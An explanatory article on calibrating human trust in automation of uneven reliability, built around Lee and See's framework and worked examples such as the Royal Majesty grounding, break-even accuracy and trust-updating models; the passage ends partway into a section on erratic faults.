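# Trust calibration in automation with uneven reliability: Lee and See's framework and generative AI

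## What trust calibration means, and the ways reliability can be uneven

Trust calibration is the match between how much a person trusts a machine and what the machine can do. It is a topic in human factors, the field that studies how people work with technical systems. Calibration is difficult when a tool is right most of the time but its user cannot tell when it is wrong. A user who accepts everything the tool produces will accept its mistakes too, while one who rejects everything, perhaps after one bad experience, loses its help. Checking each result avoids both errors, but it can take as long as doing the work by hand.

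Much of the vocabulary comes from *Trust in Automation*, a review by John Lee and Katrina See (2004), two engineers at the University of Iowa. They brought together research on trust between people and trust in machines, and asked what leads people to rely on imperfect automation when they should, and only then.

### Automation, trust and reliance

Lee and See define automation as technology that "actively selects data, transforms information, makes decisions, or controls processes". An autopilot and a chatbot that drafts a letter both fit this definition.

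Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, either a machine or another person, will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Trust is irrelevant if nothing the person wants depends on the agent. It matters little if the person can see at a glance whether the output is right, or if a mistake would have no consequences.

Lee and See define trust as an attitude, but some researchers had defined it as an expectation. Others, including Mayer, Davis and Schoorman in 1995, had defined it as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone else's actions, and a few as the state of being at risk. Lee and See distinguish these definitions using Ajzen and Fishbein's model of behaviour, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Reliance, the act of using or accepting what the machine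 does, is the behaviour at the end of this sequence.

The difference between trust and reliance matters when interpreting experiments. An operator may trust a controller but leave it off because there is no time to engage it or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Operators who doubt the controller may still use it if they are overloaded or have even less confidence in their own skill. So a count of how often people use a machine measures reliance directly, but trust only indirectly. In Lee and See's words, trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance". They also treat reliance as either on or off, while acknowledging that in practice it comes in degrees.

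Over-reliance is relying on a machine when doing so is a mistake, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it would have helped. The older literature calls these misuse and disuse, and Lee and See open with an example of each.

### A grounding and a rejection

On June 10, 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty, bound from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard, ran onto a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island. The ship's officers thought they were about 17 miles from that spot. Nobody was hurt, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the voyage in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

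About 52 minutes after departure, the cable to the ship's GPS antenna came loose. The company had set up the receiver to fall back on dead reckoning, which estimates a position from the last known one using only speed and heading. This ignores wind and current, and both wind and sea were pushing the ship west-southwest. The receiver chirped for one second, then showed SOL and DR in small characters on a screen in the chart room behind the officers' console. The map on the console showed no change the officers could notice, and the autopilot kept steering by the bad positions.

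Two safeguards might have caught the error, but both relied on the data in question. One was an alarm that compared the receiver's position with the autopilot's dead reckoning and sounded if they differed by more than 200 metres. Both positions now came from the same speed and compass readings, so they agreed. The other was the paper chart, on which the officers plotted the ship's position every hour using GPS coordinates. A separate radio system, Loran-C, showed the right position at the grounding site, and the Board found no sign that it had malfunctioned earlier. Two officers testified that they had compared it with the GPS from time to time, but the Board concluded that nobody had cross-checked deliberately.

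The cues multiplied as the ship neared land. The chief officer assumed a radar target was the buoy at the entrance to the shipping lanes, though he never saw the buoy. The target was probably a different buoy, which marked a wreck. The second officer never found the next buoy but told the master that he had, because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". He did not act when lookouts reported red lights where there should have been none, and then blue and white water dead ahead.

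In its statement of probable cause, the NTSB listed the watch officers' "overreliance on the automated features of the integrated bridge system" first, followed by poor training, poor design and the second officer's inaction. Still, the officers had good reason to trust the GPS, which had served the ship well for three and a half years. They also knew that it occasionally failed in a way that made the radar map jump about and the alarm sound, but neither happened on this voyage. Their trust was about right for the receiver's whole record but much too high for these two days.

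(Lee and See give the drift as 24 hours, the Board as more than 34. The Board's own times favour the longer figure. From the first loss of signal to the grounding is about 33 and a half hours, and from departure a little over 34.)

Under-reliance produces fewer accident reports, and the evidence for Lee and See's second case is thinner. They write that some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and so undermined the benefits. Their source is Shoshana Zuboff's study of computerised workplaces, *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988). Zuboff describes workers who had known the process through physical cues from the equipment and now sat in a control room reading symbols on screens. They could not be certain that a command had taken effect, a doubt Zuboff puts as "Have I done anything? How can I be sure?" According to *I wouldn’t bank on IT*, a review of the book, operators made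 do with closed-circuit television pictures of the floors they used to walk.

All this explains why an operator might withhold trust, but it does not show that the operators were wrong to do so. Rejecting a machine is under-reliance only if the machine would have done better, and Lee and See give no figure for what the mills lost when they introduce the case.

### Where the idea came from

By 1975 the engineer Thomas Sheridan had suggested that trust might govern how people deal with automation much as it governs how they deal with each other. In 1987 Bonnie Muir introduced the idea of calibration, which means that trust should correspond to what the machine can do. On that view, a designer who simply makes people trust a system more may make things worse.

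Ten years later Parasuraman and Riley distinguished the use of automation from its misuse, disuse and abuse. Use is an operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. Misuse is over-reliance, which can lead to poor monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is neglect of the automation. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the people who must work with it, leaving the operator with whatever tasks remain. Abuse can lead to both misuse and disuse. The Royal Majesty fits the pattern, since the Board blamed the cruise line's training and the bridge's design as well as the officers.

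Parasuraman and Riley write that false alarms are a common cause of disuse, and that they often result from ignoring how rare the dangerous condition is. For example, a hypothetical alarm might catch 99% of faults and sound wrongly on 1% of normal readings, in a plant where one reading in 1,000 is a fault. Out of 100,000 readings, 100 are faults, and the alarm catches 99 of them. It also sounds on 999 of the 99,900 normal readings. The device therefore classifies 99% of readings correctly, but only 9% of its alarms indicate real faults. An operator who stops checking when it sounds is responding sensibly to its record, but will eventually miss a fault. A single accuracy figure doesn't show that the device is much less reliable when it sounds than when it stays silent.

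### Four kinds of unevenness

A machine can do one job better than another. Dictation software might get ordinary words right nearly every time but make more mistakes with surnames. A user who knows this can proofread the surnames and skim the rest. This requires the user to trust particular functions to different degrees, instead of having one level of trust for the whole program.

The same function can also become more or less reliable over time, as the ship's receiver did. This can happen without any fault in the equipment if conditions change. A camera-based driving aid may work well on a clear afternoon and poorly in fog an hour later.

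Reliability can vary between runs on the same input. A simple calculator always gives the same answer to the same sum, but most chatbots may not, because the language model computes a probability for each possible next word, or piece of a word, and the program usually picks among them partly at random. The same question can therefore get a right answer now and a wrong one a minute later. The closest idea in Lee and See's framework is that trust should follow moment-to-moment changes in capability. But if a model gets a question right on 7 runs out of 10 by chance, there is no change in capability to follow. At most, a user can know that any single answer has a 70% chance of being right. Asking several times exposes the variation, since contradictory answers cannot all be right, but a model can also repeat the same mistake on every run.

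Reliability can also differ between inputs that look alike to the user. Suppose a program reads totals off scanned invoices and fails on files with a hidden formatting quirk. The line between the inputs a system gets right and those it gets wrong is its error boundary. A clerk would find the boundary within a week if the program failed on handwritten invoices and succeeded on printed ones. But because the clerk cannot see the quirk, a year of experience may teach them little beyond the program's average accuracy.

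These kinds overlap, and which one a user faces can depend on where the user is. In the chart room of the Royal Majesty, the letters DR showed that the receiver had changed, but nothing at the console did, so good and bad positions looked the same there. An engineer would describe the fault as a change over time, but for the officer at the console it was also a case of lookalike inputs, and remembering the receiver's past performance better would not have helped.

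### Uniform error, and when relying pays

Any claim that uneven reliability does harm needs a comparison case. Here that case is uniform error, meaning that the machine is equally likely to err on every task, whatever the user can see about the task. Users still cannot predict individual errors; if a machine errs on a random tenth of its answers, they cannot tell which tenth. But they do not have to learn where the machine is weak, because it is no worse at one kind of task than at another.

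A fair comparison of uniform and uneven reliability holds average accuracy fixed. For example, one machine might be right 90% of the time on every kind of task, and another 99% of the time on half its tasks and 81% on the other half. Both average 90%, so any difference in how people fare with them comes from the spread. Comparing the uneven machine with a uniform one at 95% would mix the effect of the spread with the effect of average accuracy. The mix of tasks also has to stay fixed. If the tasks the uneven machine does worse on grow to four-fifths of the work, its average falls to 84.6% even though the machine hasn't changed, while the uniform one stays at 90%.

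How accurate is accurate enough depends on the stakes. Let the gain be what a right answer brings, and the loss what a wrong answer costs once the user has accepted it, both measured against doing the job without the machine. If p is the chance that the machine is right, relying on it is worth, on average, p × gain − (1 − p) × loss. That comes out above zero when p is greater than the break-even accuracy:

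break-even accuracy = loss / (gain + loss)

If a right answer saves ten minutes and a wrong one wastes forty, the break-even accuracy is 40 / (10 + 40), or 80%. A machine that is right 90% of the time saves the user an average of five minutes per task, while one that is right 70% of the time loses the user five.

Treating reliance as a choice between options with different payoffs is an established approach. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) lists misjudging the value of the automated or manual option as one cause of both misuse and disuse. The formula shows that this mistake is easy to make when the possible loss is large. On the Royal Majesty, skipping a comparison with Loran-C saved an officer perhaps a minute but risked the ship. The break-even accuracy for skipping it was therefore very close to 100%, and three and a half good years are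 weak evidence of reliability that high. The p in the formula is also the chance of being right on the task at hand, and a machine's overall average becomes a worse estimate of p as its reliability becomes more uneven.

### Trust calibration and confidence calibration

Research on AI also uses "calibration" to mean confidence calibration, which is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the answers a well-calibrated model gives with 80% confidence, about 80% are correct. Unlike trust calibration, which concerns the person, confidence calibration is a property of the model, and researchers can measure it without a user.

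A model's confidence can be well calibrated when its user's trust is not, and vice versa. A model may report its confidence accurately to a user who ignores it and accepts every answer. Another may report 99% confidence in every answer and be right 70% of the time, but a user who has learned to discount that figure can still trust the model about as much as it deserves. Even well-calibrated confidence may not help a user decide which answers to reject. A model that is right on 70% of its answers and reports 70% confidence in each is perfectly calibrated, but its user cannot tell from those reports which answers are wrong.

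## Lee and See's framework: calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See wanted to explain how trust in a machine forms, how it leads to reliance, and when that trust is appropriate. They judge whether trust is appropriate by its calibration, resolution and specificity. The last two matter most when a machine does some things well and others badly.

### Trust between belief and intention

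In Lee and See's account, trust comes after a person's beliefs about a machine and before any intention to use it. Beliefs are the information the person has, for example that a pump controller has run for a month without a fault. Trust is how the person feels about the controller given those beliefs. Workload, self-confidence and lack of time affect the later stages, intention and use, so researchers who defined trust as either one would be counting those influences as trust.

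The distinction affects how to respond when operators keep switching a controller off. If they doubt the controller, evidence of its reliability might change their minds. If they switch it off because it takes ten minutes to set up, that evidence will not help, and the remedy is a quicker set-up.

Later research has often blurred the difference between trust and reliance. In their survey of 96 publications, *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023) write that most studies do not explicitly distinguish the two. Benk and Sokol (2026) write in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that researchers count how often people follow an AI's predictions and use the count to measure both trust and reliance.

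### The diagram of trust against capability

Lee and See draw a diagram with the machine's capability along the bottom and the person's trust up the side. On the diagonal, trust matches capability. Points above the diagonal represent overtrust, which may lead to over-reliance, and points below it represent distrust, which may lead to under-reliance. Trust is better calibrated the closer it is to the diagonal.

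The axes have no units, so here capability is the percentage of tasks the machine gets right, and trust is the percentage the user expects it to get right. This simplifies trust, because an expected percentage is a belief, not an attitude. A user who expects a machine to get 90% of tasks right when it gets 70% right is 20 points above the diagonal.

Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes different levels of capability. It is poor when a wide range of capability corresponds to a narrow range of trust. For example, if a user's trust rises only from 70% to 79% as the machines she works with go from 50% to 95% accurate, her trust appears on the diagram as a nearly flat line that crosses the diagonal at 75%. She trusts machines that are less than 75% accurate too much and more accurate ones too little.

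Good resolution does not guarantee good calibration. A colleague of hers might always expect 15 points more than a machine delivers. His line runs parallel to the diagonal, so he can rank the machines correctly while overtrusting all of them. Telling him to expect less would help, but the same advice would worsen the first user's distrust of the best machines, because her problem is the slope of the line, not its height.

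### Functional and temporal specificity

A point on the diagram stands for one person's trust in one thing at one time. Specificity is how narrowly the person defines that thing and time.

Functional specificity is the degree to which trust reflects what each function or mode of the machine can do, rather than the machine as a whole. People can trust parts of a system separately. In experiments that Lee and See cite (discussed in the next section), a fault in one controller did not lower operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently. How finely operators distinguish between functions depends on their goals and the information available to them.

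Temporal specificity is how quickly trust follows changes in the automation's capability. When it is high, trust changes from moment to moment with capability, and when it is low, trust reflects only long-term changes. It includes adjusting to a new situation before anything has gone wrong, as when a driver trusts a camera-based aid less because fog is coming in. Lee and See compare low temporal specificity to a time delay. The user keeps relying on a machine after it has got worse and keeps avoiding it after it has recovered, so reliance becomes unstable.

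Functional specificity and resolution are easy to confuse. If a user trusts a tool's best function at 77% and its worst at 73%, her trust has some functional specificity because it differs between functions. But if the functions' reliability differs by 40 percentage points, her trust has very poor resolution.

### A tool with one strong and one weak function

Suppose a tool is right 95% of the time on one function and 55% of the time on another, and a user needs both equally often, so the tool's average accuracy is 75%. If she trusts both functions at 75%, a study that compared her overall trust with the tool's overall accuracy would record perfect calibration, even though her trust has no functional specificity.

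If a right answer saves her ten minutes and a wrong one wastes forty, she breaks even when a function is 80% accurate. She trusts each function only 75%, so she rejects both. Rejecting the weak one is correct, but the strong one would have saved her an average of 7.5 minutes per use.

If a right answer instead saves fifteen minutes and a wrong one wastes thirty-five, the break-even accuracy is 70%. Her trust is above that, so she accepts both functions. This time she is right to accept the strong function, but she loses an average of 7.5 minutes each time she uses the weak one. A user who trusts each function at its own level avoids both mistakes.

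| Break-even accuracy | User who trusts both at 75% | User who trusts them at 95% and 55% |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | Rejects both; saves nothing | Accepts only the strong function; saves 3.75 minutes per task |
| 70% | Accepts both; saves 2.5 minutes per task | Accepts only the strong function; saves 6.25 minutes per task |

The savings are averages over all her tasks, including those she does by hand. In both rows, the lack of specificity reduces her savings by 3.75 minutes per task.

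Low functional specificity would make no difference if the break-even accuracy were below 55% or above 95%. She should accept both functions at 50% and reject both at 97%, and she does. Functional specificity changes the outcome only when the break-even accuracy lies between the two functions' accuracies, which happens more often the further apart they are.

She doesn't need to know the exact accuracies either. Trust of 85% in the strong function and 60% in the weak one is off by 10 and 5 points, yet it leads to the right decision in both rows. Trusting them at 77% and 73% leads to the same mistakes as trusting both at 75%. So a user needs only enough resolution to tell whether each function's accuracy is above or below break-even, because more precision wouldn't change these decisions.

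### Performance, process and purpose

Lee and See sort the information that supports trust into three kinds. Performance is what the machine does, including its record so far. Process is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether the person is using it as the designers intended.

A cyclist whose route planner has got her to work on time for a year has performance information about it. If she learns that it calculates times from distance and ignores hills, she has process information, which gives her a reason to doubt the planner in a hilly town even if she has never seen it fail. If she learns that its designers made it for cars, she has purpose information.

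The scheme adapts one that Mayer, Davis and Schoorman used for trust between people, which bases trust on ability, integrity and benevolence. Lee and See fitted the terms from fourteen earlier accounts of trust into their three categories. One of these accounts was Zuboff's sequence of trial and error, understanding and a leap of faith.

Muir had expected trust in machines to develop in stages, from performance through process to purpose, much as trust between partners grows from predictability into faith. But Muir and Moray found the opposite order in a 1996 test. Operators who had read a description of what the automation was for began with faith in it and judged its predictability later. Lee and See conclude that performance, process and purpose are kinds of information, not stages, so people start from whichever they have. A new user has no record of the automation's performance but may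 well have read about its purpose.

Users can also infer one kind of information from another, such as how a machine works from watching it, or how well it will do from knowing its method. Lee and See argue that trust suffers when these inferences conflict with each other or with what the person sees. They also argue, from research on human relationships, that trust based on several kinds of information is more stable than trust based on one. The officers of the Royal Majesty, the cruise ship that ran aground, had a GPS receiver that had given good positions for three and a half years. That record could not show how far the ship would drift once the receiver was calculating positions without allowing for wind and current. To judge the drift, the officers needed process information, in this case which method the receiver was using.

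### Analytic, analogical and affective trust

Lee and See then ask how people take this information in, and again distinguish three ways.

The analytic way to form trust is to reason from evidence. A pharmacist might log a dispensing machine's errors and weigh the error rate against the harm a mistake could do. The break-even formula is also analytic. Lee and See accept that such calculations help work out how much trust a machine deserves, but they doubt that trust usually develops this way, since even experts seldom decide by conscious calculation.

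Analogical trust comes from categories, rules and reputation. People trust an engineer they have never met because of the training and regulation behind the title. Hearsay works in a similar way. In a 1995 experiment by Bliss, Dunn and Fuller, which Lee and See cite, false alarms tended to make people slower to respond to warnings. Gossip that understated the false-alarm rate counteracted this effect. The alarm was no more reliable, so the gossip had moved people's behaviour away from what the alarm's record justified.

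Affective trust is an emotional reaction to having one's expectations met or disappointed. Lee and See quote a boiler operator from Zuboff's interviews who used to judge the boiler by its sound, the colour of the fire and the smell. After computerisation he said, "I feel uncomfortable being away from these sights and smells." He would feel this discomfort even if the new controls were just as accurate.

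Lee and See regard trust as ultimately affective, and think feeling influences analysis more than analysis influences feeling. Their evidence is indirect because it comes from gambling experiments rather than studies of people using machines. Healthy people in these experiments showed a bodily stress response to risky choices, and began avoiding them, before they could identify which choices were risky. People with damage to part of the prefrontal cortex did much worse, even though such patients can still reason. These results show that emotion helps people make decisions.

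In one study, a formal photograph of the author made a research article seem more trustworthy, and an informal one made it seem less so. In another, more realistic images led people to rely more on an aid that pointed out targets. Such display features can move a user away from the diagonal, where trust matches the machine's capability, without any change in the machine. A designer can add them without meaning to mislead anyone.

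### The closed loop

Lee and See describe trust and reliance as a loop. A display shows the machine's behaviour, and the person forms beliefs about the machine from the display and from what others say. These beliefs shape the person's trust. Trust, along with other considerations, influences whether the person intends to rely on the machine. That intention may lead to reliance, which affects what the person sees next.

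In a hypothetical dairy, an automatic controller runs a pump, but a worn valve has made it slow to respond. The operator sees the temperature drifting on the display and has heard from the previous shift that the controller is unreliable, so she comes to believe that it has a fault. How far her trust falls depends partly on her general readiness to trust and on the culture of the plant. Whether she decides to take over depends on how busy she is, how risky the drift seems and how well she thinks she can run the pump herself. She may then fail to carry out her decision because she has too little time or gets a setting wrong.

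If she does take over, the display shows the results of her own control. When a mechanic replaces the valve the next day, she can't see that the controller is working properly again, because it is off. Her trust stays low, so she leaves it off. An operator who trusts a controller highly, by contrast, may check it less often, miss the occasional faults that would have lowered that trust, and come to trust it still more.

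The loop can turn a small difference in initial trust into a large one. Of two operators who start with nearly the same trust, one may switch the controller on and the other leave it off. The first sees it working and trusts it more, while the second learns nothing about how it performs and may trust it less. Lee and See suggest that this is one reason people differ so much in their trust of the same machine. In *Measure and Manage Trust in Human-AI Conversations*, a dissertation supervised by John Lee, Li (2023) found that people's trust diverged when the automation's reliability was low.

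How easily someone can get stuck distrusting automation depends on its type. If an aid highlights possible targets on a screen, people who ignore its suggestions can still compare them with what they see for themselves. But they can watch a pump controller work only by letting it run the pump.

Lee and See cite research on trust between people which found that those with a general readiness to trust were no more gullible than others and were better at predicting who was trustworthy. They suggest, as a hypothesis to test, that such people may also be better at adjusting their trust to what a machine can do.

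### Advice for designers

Lee and See's first recommendation is "Design for appropriate trust, not greater trust". Most of the others follow from the three kinds of information. They advise designers to show the machine's past performance, reveal intermediate results so that people can follow the process, and explain the machine's purpose in terms of the user's goals. They also advise designers to simplify the algorithms where possible and to take care with human-like features, such as a conversational voice, which can create false expectations.

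For uneven reliability, Lee and See's most relevant advice is to show users how the automation's past performance depends on the situation. If the two-function tool displayed its overall accuracy of 75%, the figure would be true, but it would encourage the user to trust both functions equally, which is what caused her mistakes. Displaying 95% for one function and 55% for the other would show her how much to trust each. Lee and See also recommend training users on how reliability varies, and cite a study in which such training made air traffic controllers' trust in decision aids more appropriate when the aids' reliability depended on the situation.

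They also separate trustworthy automation, which works well, from trustable automation, which people can judge well. The two can conflict, because the best-performing algorithm may be too complicated for its users to understand. In that case, a simpler, less capable machine might lead to better results overall. Li describes what looks like an example, a planning system that NASA was developing in 2002. The system gained an engine that could produce an optimal plan for the day at the press of a button, but the engine was almost dropped from the mission because the staff found its plans hard to change and check.

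Lee and See call their guidance tentative and note that very little research had looked at how individual or cultural differences affect trust in machines. Researchers have since run many more experiments, but nearly all in artificial settings. Of the 96 publications that Wischnewski and colleagues reviewed, 61 reported laboratory studies and 40 reported online studies (some reported both), but none reported a field study. It is therefore much less certain whether these methods of calibrating trust work over months of ordinary use.

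### Where the framework falls short

The diagram has only one axis for capability. Plotting each function separately helps, but somebody first has to decide what counts as a function. A program may translate business letters well and handwritten family letters badly, even though "translating letters" might seem like one function. If the inputs a program gets wrong look just like those it gets right, the user cannot tell which point on the diagram applies.

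Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, met this problem when they built a chatbot that tries to detect miscalibrated trust during use. Their program rates the user's trust and the chatbot's trustworthiness on the same scale from 0 to 1 and subtracts one from the other. If the gap exceeds a threshold, it displays a warning and sends the language model a corrective prompt. They ran it for fifteen sessions on hiring, financial and legal tasks. Afterwards they identified a flaw in the estimate of trustworthiness, which started from a general benchmark score and used no evidence about the task at hand. A lawyer's trust could therefore match that score and still be far too high for the document she was working on.

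A deeper objection is that capability may have no definite value to plot. Benk and Sokol argue that trust calibration presupposes known right answers, a stable standard to judge the machine against, and a decision whose goals and options are already fixed. They imagine a hiker who asks an AI tool which path to take as a storm approaches. The tool recommends the shorter path, correctly identifying it as shorter, but that path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and injures her head. Her trust in the tool's answer was justified, but the decision went badly because finding the shortest path was the wrong goal. Benk and Sokol accept that calibration is useful when a problem is well defined. Many tasks done with machines are well defined, such as reading a ship's position or totalling an invoice, but a request for career advice is not.

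Treating reliance as on or off also ignores that careful users often check an answer before accepting it. Checking can change the conclusion of the two-function example. In the case where a right answer saves ten minutes and a wrong one wastes forty, suppose a four-minute check catches every error. Without checking, the weak function loses the user an average of 12.5 minutes. With checking, it saves an average of 5.5 minutes before subtracting the four for the check, or 1.5 minutes net. The strong function is still better unchecked, saving an average of 7.5 minutes compared with 5.5 after subtracting the check. Her best policy is therefore to use both functions and check only the weak one, so she still needs functional specificity to decide where to check.

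The idea of purpose has a different weakness, which is that designers and users may not want the same thing. Between people, this part of trust rests on goodwill, but Lee and See acknowledge that automation has no intentions of its own. *Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)* (2024) explains that they therefore replaced benevolence with the designers' intentions. This works well for a pump controller, whose designers and operators both want the milk at the right temperature, but less well when the designers want something the user does not. A video service that recommends whatever will keep people watching may do exactly what its designers intended while keeping a viewer up later than she wanted. Li argues that researchers can no longer assume that people and machines share a goal, particularly in teams where several people and AI systems have different objectives.

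### Chiou and Lee's revision

John Lee himself replied to some of these problems in *Trusting Automation* (Chiou and Lee, 2023), which argues that research on calibration has neglected the relationship between people and increasingly capable machines, as well as outcomes for the whole system such as cooperation and resilience. In Chiou and Lee's view, the designer's goal is "to support a process of trusting through automation responsivity", rather than to maximise trust or even to calibrate it.

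They analyse this process with four concepts, which Li explains in more detail. The situation is the choices, incentives and possibly competing goals that make trust matter. Semiotics covers the information that people and machines convey to each other. Sequence is the order in which they act, whether in turn, at the same time or freely. Strategy is the range of actions through which they can cooperate. In the 2004 framework, a supervisor decides whether to use a machine, whereas here the person and the machine influence each other. For instance, a worker who dislikes a proposed schedule could tell the planning software why and get a better one, rather than only accept or reject it.

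In *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, Chiou and Jessica Lee define responsivity as a machine's ability to foresee and supply what would be useful in a range of circumstances, given the goals at hand. (Jessica Lee, of Arizona State University, is not the Lee who co-wrote the 2004 paper.) They acknowledge the criticism that the relational view is too abstract to test, and propose five working criteria. A responsive machine has the resources for its task and gives timely notice when it lacks them. It anticipates what the person needs or might miss, makes clear who is doing what, keeps track of the context, and puts shared goals ahead of one person's local goals.

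Lee, Chiou and colleagues (2025) developed the criteria into a rating scale in *Validating a Contextual Trust Assessment Instrument for AI-Embedded Systems*. In a survey, people rated machines significantly higher when the task suited the machine than when it did not. The researchers also designed an experiment in which 110 people search hundreds of news documents for a terrorist threat, using a more or a less responsive language model. In pilot data, the more responsive version got higher ratings, which suggests that people notice the difference. The ratings don't show whether responsivity helps people find the threat or rely on the model only when they should.

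The revision deals best with the limits on reliance and purpose, since it allows for negotiation and conflicting goals. Users still need to calibrate their trust, however. A responsive version of the two-function tool would warn the user whenever she turned to the weak function, so she would not have to discover the difference herself. But the tool can only do this if it can detect that it is likely to be wrong, and she would then have to judge how far to trust its warnings. Users may also trust an attentive, cooperative machine more than its accuracy justifies, a danger Lee and See had warned of with conversational voices.

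## How trust rises and falls as errors are seen

People adjust their trust in a machine as they watch it succeed and fail. In the early 1990s, John Lee and Neville Moray measured these adjustments trial by trial as operators ran a computer simulation of a milk pasteurisation plant.

### Faults in a pasteurisation plant

In Lee and Moray's 1992 experiment, each operator ran two pumps and a heater, and could control each by hand or leave it to an automatic controller. The operators did 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after each trial. On trials 26 and 40, a pump failed to respond accurately. According to *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), trust rose slightly while the pump was reliable and fell sharply after each failure.

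Lee and See report that trust fell after a transient fault, then partly recovered over several trials. When the fault was lasting, trust fell until the operators understood it and learned to compensate for it. Trust could then rise even though the pump had not improved, because the operators could now get good results from it.

Lee and Moray described these changes with a time-series model in which trust after one trial depends partly on trust after the previous trial. The effect of a fault is therefore largest at first and then fades. Lee and See, citing a 1994 paper by Lee and Moray, write that such a model accounted for 60% to 86% of the variance in operators' reliance. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) shows that trust did not explain all of that by itself, because the model also included operators' confidence in their own manual control and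 each operator's bias for or against automation. In a further experiment with different faults, the model again described how operators used the controllers.

Self-confidence matters because an operator who loses trust in a controller needs an alternative. Lee and See cite a study of drivers using a car navigation aid that made errors. The errors lowered trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city, who were confident of finding their own way, than among drivers in an unfamiliar city.

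### A simple rule for updating trust

A simplified rule shows how this kind of updating works:

new trust = old trust + a × (outcome − old trust)

Here trust is the chance of success the user expects, from 0 to 1. The outcome is 1 if the machine was right and 0 if it was wrong. The number a, also between 0 and 1, sets how far each outcome moves trust. If a is 0.2 and trust is 0.90, one failure lowers trust by 0.2 × 0.90, to 0.72. Five successes in a row then raise it to 0.78, 0.82, 0.86, 0.89 and 0.91, which is the first value above 0.90.

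The failure lowered her trust by 18 points, whereas a success at 0.90 would have raised it by only 2, even with the same a. The difference arises only because a user with high trust expects success, so a failure is further from her expectation. At 0.50, a success and a failure would change her trust by the same amount.

*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* lists three properties that researchers have found in trust. Trust at one moment depends on trust the moment before (continuity), failures affect it more than successes (negativity bias), and it settles down over repeated use of the same machine (stabilisation). A larger fall in trust after a failure than rise after a success is not enough to show negativity bias, since the rule produces the same pattern without it.

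*Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) reports an experiment in which average trust in a robot that delivered building materials started at 65.3. It rose to 76.5 after the robot succeeded and showed a happy face, then dropped to 57.0 after a failure. The fall was much larger in points, but if the scores are treated as percentages, trust moved about 0.32 of the way to 100 in the rise and about 0.25 of the way to 0 in the fall. These fractions are the values of *a*, so the rule fits both changes without extra weight on failures. Trust returned to 65.6 after the robot apologised with a sad face, although the apology was no evidence that it would do better next time.

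The weight people put on failures also varies. *Learning to Trust* (2026) estimated separate learning rates after errors and correct answers for people working with an AI that stated its confidence. When the AI was overconfident, the learning rate for baseline trust was 0.46 after errors and 0.29 after correct answers. In another condition the order reversed, and the rates were 0.14 after errors and 0.51 after correct answers. The paper attributes this to people learning most from whichever outcome is more informative about that particular AI.

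### What happens when reliability alternates

The value of *a* determines how quickly trust follows a change in the machine's reliability, a property Lee and See call temporal specificity. Suppose a machine is right 95% of the time for 40 tasks, then 55% of the time for the next 40, and keeps alternating with no sign of when it changes. Its user has a break-even accuracy of 80%, so she should rely on it only during the 95% periods. She sees whether the machine was right on every task, even when she does the task herself.

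If a is 0.02, her trust moves only between 67% and 83% on average. She relies on the machine for roughly the last nine tasks of each good spell and the first six of each bad one. She misses most of the benefit because her trust is still adjusting when the machine's reliability changes again.

If a is 0.3, her trust makes up most of the difference within five tasks, but it also reacts to chance results. In a good spell, one failure lowers her trust from 95% to about 67%, and she needs two successes before she will rely on the machine again. In a bad spell, three right answers in a row raise her trust from 55% to 85%, and a machine that is right 55% of the time has about a one in six chance of getting any three tasks in a row right. No single value of a avoids both slow adjustment and overreaction to chance, and the best compromise depends on how often the machine's reliability changes.

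Neither value helps if reliability changes from one task to the next. Suppose the user of the two-function tool from the previous section, with its accuracies of 95% and 55%, alternates between the functions. If she has a single level of trust for the whole tool and a is 0.2, her trust averages 77% just before she uses the weak function and 73% just before she uses the strong one. This is the wrong way round, and it happens because she always comes to the weak function just after the strong one has raised her trust. A higher a widens the gap. She needs to update her trust in each function separately.

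Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, tested this rule and several rivals on data from 240 students. The students classified ships with an automated adviser's help, learned after each ship whether the advice had been right, and then estimated the chance that the next piece of advice would be right. In two of the eight conditions, the adviser's reliability alternated between 95% and 55% every 40 ships, without warning. Across the experiments, estimates moved towards the true reliability but lagged behind it and did not fully reach it. The most recent outcome had a large effect on the estimates.

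The model that fitted best in seven of the eight conditions uses a slow and a fast version of the rule. The slow version, with an average a between 0.01 and 0.04 depending on the condition, normally supplies the estimate. The fast version, with an average a between 0.11 and 0.44, takes over when the two estimates differ by more than a threshold, since a large difference suggests that the machine has changed. This lets people ignore most chance errors but still react to a real change.

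Not everyone learned this way. The best-fitting model was clear for 83% of the students, but among these students it was the rule, with either one learning speed or two, for only 26% to 61%, depending on the condition. The students were also estimating reliability, not rating their trust.

Unlike most users, they also found out about every error. The rule counts an error the user doesn't notice as a success. If a machine is right 90% of the time and a user notices only half its errors, she sees a success rate of 95%, and her trust will settle around that level whatever the value of a.

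More experience does not correct for unnoticed errors. After 20 tasks with the same machine, luck alone would typically put the success rate she has seen about 7 points away from the true one. After 500 tasks, that would shrink to little more than 1 point, but the 5-point gap from unnoticed errors would remain. *The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (2026), a study in *Human Factors*, tests how sensitive and well calibrated people's estimates are when both their exposure to a decision aid and the noticeability of its errors vary.

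### A small erratic fault and a large steady one

People's trust seems to depend on the kind of error, although the rule treats all errors alike. Lee and See report that a small fault with unpredictable results lowered trust more than a large but constant one, citing Muir and Moray (1996) and Moray, Inagaki and Itoh (2000).

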